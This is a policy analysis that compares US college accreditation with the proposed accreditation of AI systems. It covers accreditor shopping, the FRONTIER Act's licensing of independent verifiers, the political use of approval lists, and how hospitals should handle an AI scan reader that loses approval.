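### Colleges and the choice of accreditor

American colleges need approval from a recognised accreditor before their students can receive federal aid. This aid exceeds $100 billion a year in grants and loans, so losing accreditation can close a college. GAO reported in December 2014 that accreditors had ended the accreditation of only about 1% of colleges over four and a half years, though they had imposed lesser sanctions more often. Accreditors were more likely to sanction colleges with weak finances, but on average they were no more likely to sanction colleges with weak student outcomes than those with strong ones.

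The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) shows how hard it is to remove an accreditor. It accredited campuses of two large for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, until the chains collapsed in 2015 and 2016. The Department of Education stopped recognizing ACICS in December 2016. In March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had failed to consider evidence from ACICS. The department, under a new administration, restored recognition later that year, then ended it again in August 2022. By then ACICS accredited fewer than 30 colleges, down from more than 200.

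Each time, colleges had up to 18 months to find another accreditor, and their students could still receive aid during that period. Many found one, while others closed. The grace period protected students who had done nothing wrong, but it also kept public money going to some colleges that a competent accreditor might have refused to accredit years earlier.

In August 2026 the department proposed to make it easier to start an accreditor and to change accreditors. Its notice, the Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), would drop the requirement that a new accreditor work for two years before seeking recognition. Penn Hill Group's *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026), a consultancy's summary, compares the other changes with the present rules:

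| Matter | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changing accreditor | The college needs the department's approval beforehand | No prior approval, unless the department finds that the college is evading oversight or misleading people |
| After a recent probation or loss of accreditation | Generally no change for two years | No automatic bar |
| Telling students | No comparable duty listed | Notice to the public, students and recent graduates within 10 days |
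| Student results | Accreditors set their own standards | Accreditors set minimum expectations, where appropriate, for education, jobs and earnings |

The department wants more competition, which could lower fees, shorten waits and help unusual colleges that existing accreditors don't understand. But in discussing earlier reforms, it acknowledged that weaker colleges "could find more lenient accrediting agencies". Few colleges changed accreditor after those reforms, which is mildly reassuring, although those that did may have been the ones that most needed supervision.

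Shopping for approval can get a dangerous system accredited even when every accreditor is honest. Suppose each accreditor wrongly approves a dangerous scan reader 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try only one has a 40% chance of approval. If it can keep applying until one approves, the chance rises to 78% with three accreditors and 92% with five. The increase would be smaller if accreditors tended to miss the same faults.

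More accreditors would still shorten the wait. If one accreditor can examine 50 products a year and 200 are waiting, the last developer waits four years, while five working at the same rate could clear the queue in under ten months. To gain that speed without encouraging developers to try one accreditor after another, an AI law could put every application and refusal on a register. It could also require a second accreditor to explain in writing why it disagreed with the first, and bar developers from switching for a year after a refusal. Colleges now face a similar two-year bar, which the department proposes to remove.

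### Few developers and few examiners

Competition among accreditors requires enough customers and experts, and frontier AI is short of both. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties cover only the very largest developers, which could leave two or three IVOs with a handful of clients. The bill therefore requires GAO to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out.

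The bill by the U.S. House of Representatives is unusually firm about removing an IVO. The Commerce Department must revoke the licence if it finds any of these:

- the plan on which the IVO won its licence is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from that plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored adequate recommendations;
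- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its other duties under the bill.

Obsolescence is a sensible ground for revoking a licence, and Medicare's rules could have used it for accreditors whose checklists missed subtle problems. But compulsory revocation may make officials slower to act, because they can avoid it only by not finding the methods obsolete. If one of two IVOs loses its licence, the other has to take on all its clients or leave them without an assessor. To avoid that, a regulator might well decide that the IVO's methods were not yet obsolete. Temporary limits on new clients would be easier to use, and the department could include them in its regulations.

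The developer's position is also unclear when its IVO loses its licence. The section that requires very large developers to retain an IVO gives no grace period for replacing it, though the department could set one by regulation. The 18 months that colleges receive would be too long for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but a developer would probably need several months to bring in a new IVO safely.

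The cost of approval matters more to smaller companies than a shortage of competitors. The $720,000 a year estimated earlier for keeping a scan reader's certificate current is 0.36% of revenue for a developer with $200 million in sales and 36% for one with $2 million. A small company with a better product might sell itself to a larger rival instead of paying. Fees that rise with revenue would help, though large developers would then subsidise examinations of their competitors.

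Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have nobody willing to pay for their examination. If 50 hospitals use the same free model, they could share the $720,000 and pay $14,400 each. But each would rather wait for another to pay, so the model could drop off the list even though all 50 wanted it. A hospital association or public fund could pay for the examination, provided every hospital ran the same version. Without such an arrangement, an accredited-only rule would favour models with an owner who profits from selling access.

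### Political uses of an approval list

A government that controls who may approve products can use that control for purposes other than safety. The college proposals are a mild example because each side accuses the other of doing so. The Department of Education argues that accreditors used their power to impose "illegal and discriminatory ideology" on colleges. Its proposal would bar accreditors from encouraging race-based preferences and require them to set expectations about intellectual diversity. A college that disagrees with those aims cannot easily refuse, since it needs an accreditor and the accreditor needs the department's recognition.

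The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more direct case. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October.

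Such a designation is the reverse of an approval list, since it names a supplier to avoid. Whether the Pentagon used it properly remains in dispute. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military buyer has reason to worry about a supplier that can change a product after delivery. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The two rulings show at least that a government can use a security list against a supplier in a dispute over contract terms, and that the supplier's protection may depend on which law the government uses.

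An accredited-only rule would extend this risk from defence contracts to hospitals and banks. Private accreditors offer some protection, because an official who wants a product off the list must first persuade or threaten the accreditor. The legislature can add further protection by requiring written technical reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the Secretary of Commerce must set out the facts behind a final emergency order and the conditions for lifting it. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, a technical assessment must apply them. The Secretary must also consult the official in charge of AI security, but does not need their agreement.

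### A hospital network loses its main model

When a bond loses its rating, every investor whose rules require that rating may have to sell at the same time. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that downgrades in 2007 and 2008 "wreaked havoc across markets and firms". Deployers would face a similar problem if an AI system lost its accreditation, because everyone required to use an accredited system might have to stop using it at once.

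Suppose a large hospital network reads 20,000 chest scans a week, of which 100 show a tumour. Eighty of those 100 scans come from newer scanners and 20 from older ones. Radiologists working alone miss 15% of tumours on either type of scanner. When they use the network's AI model, they miss 10% on newer scanners but 40% on older ones, because they have come to rely on the model and it performs badly on older images. The accreditor discovers this and withdraws its approval. A replacement will take 12 weeks to buy, install and test.

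| Response | Missed per week, newer scanners | Missed per week, older scanners | Missed in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model at once | 12 | 3 | 180 |
| Keep using it until the replacement is ready | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Stop at once on older scanners, keep it on newer ones | 8 | 3 | 132 |

Partial withdrawal is the best of the three options, and immediate complete withdrawal is slightly better than carrying on as before. Partial withdrawal avoids 48 of the misses that a complete stop would cause. The difference could be larger in practice, since radiologists who suddenly lose the software may fall behind, which would delay some patients' diagnoses. If the fault affected every scanner and radiologists using the model missed 20% of all tumours, 12 more weeks would mean 240 misses, and the network should stop using it at once.

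A fixed grace period would therefore be a mistake. The right delay depends on whether the system is worse than what the hospital would use instead, which often follows from why it lost approval:

| Why approval ended | What it says about the system | Reasonable transition |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous fault in some uses | Those uses are unsafe | Stop them at once; allow weeks or months for the rest |
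| A dangerous fault in every use | It is worse than working without it | Stop at once |
| The developer released an unexamined update | Nobody knows yet | Return to the approved version within days |
| The accreditor lost its recognition | Nothing new, though its earlier approvals deserve less trust | Several months, with the riskiest products examined first |
| The developer stopped paying for accreditation | Nothing new at first | A few months, with no new buyers |

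When the accreditor withdrew approval, it would have to tell hospitals immediately why it did so and which versions and uses were affected. A secrecy rule like Medicare's would prevent the network in this example from choosing the partial withdrawal. The law should also keep hospitals responsible for what they do during a transition, so that they cannot use permission to continue as an excuse to ignore new misses. Each extension should require new evidence, because a developer with thousands of dependent customers can always argue that the deadline is too soon.

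Time alone may not be enough if only one other scan reader is accredited. Hundreds of hospitals would need it in the same 12 weeks, and its supplier might lack the staff to install it or raise its price. The network could prepare by keeping a second accredited product ready at one or two of its hospitals. That would cost money every year, and it would help only if the second product used a different underlying model.
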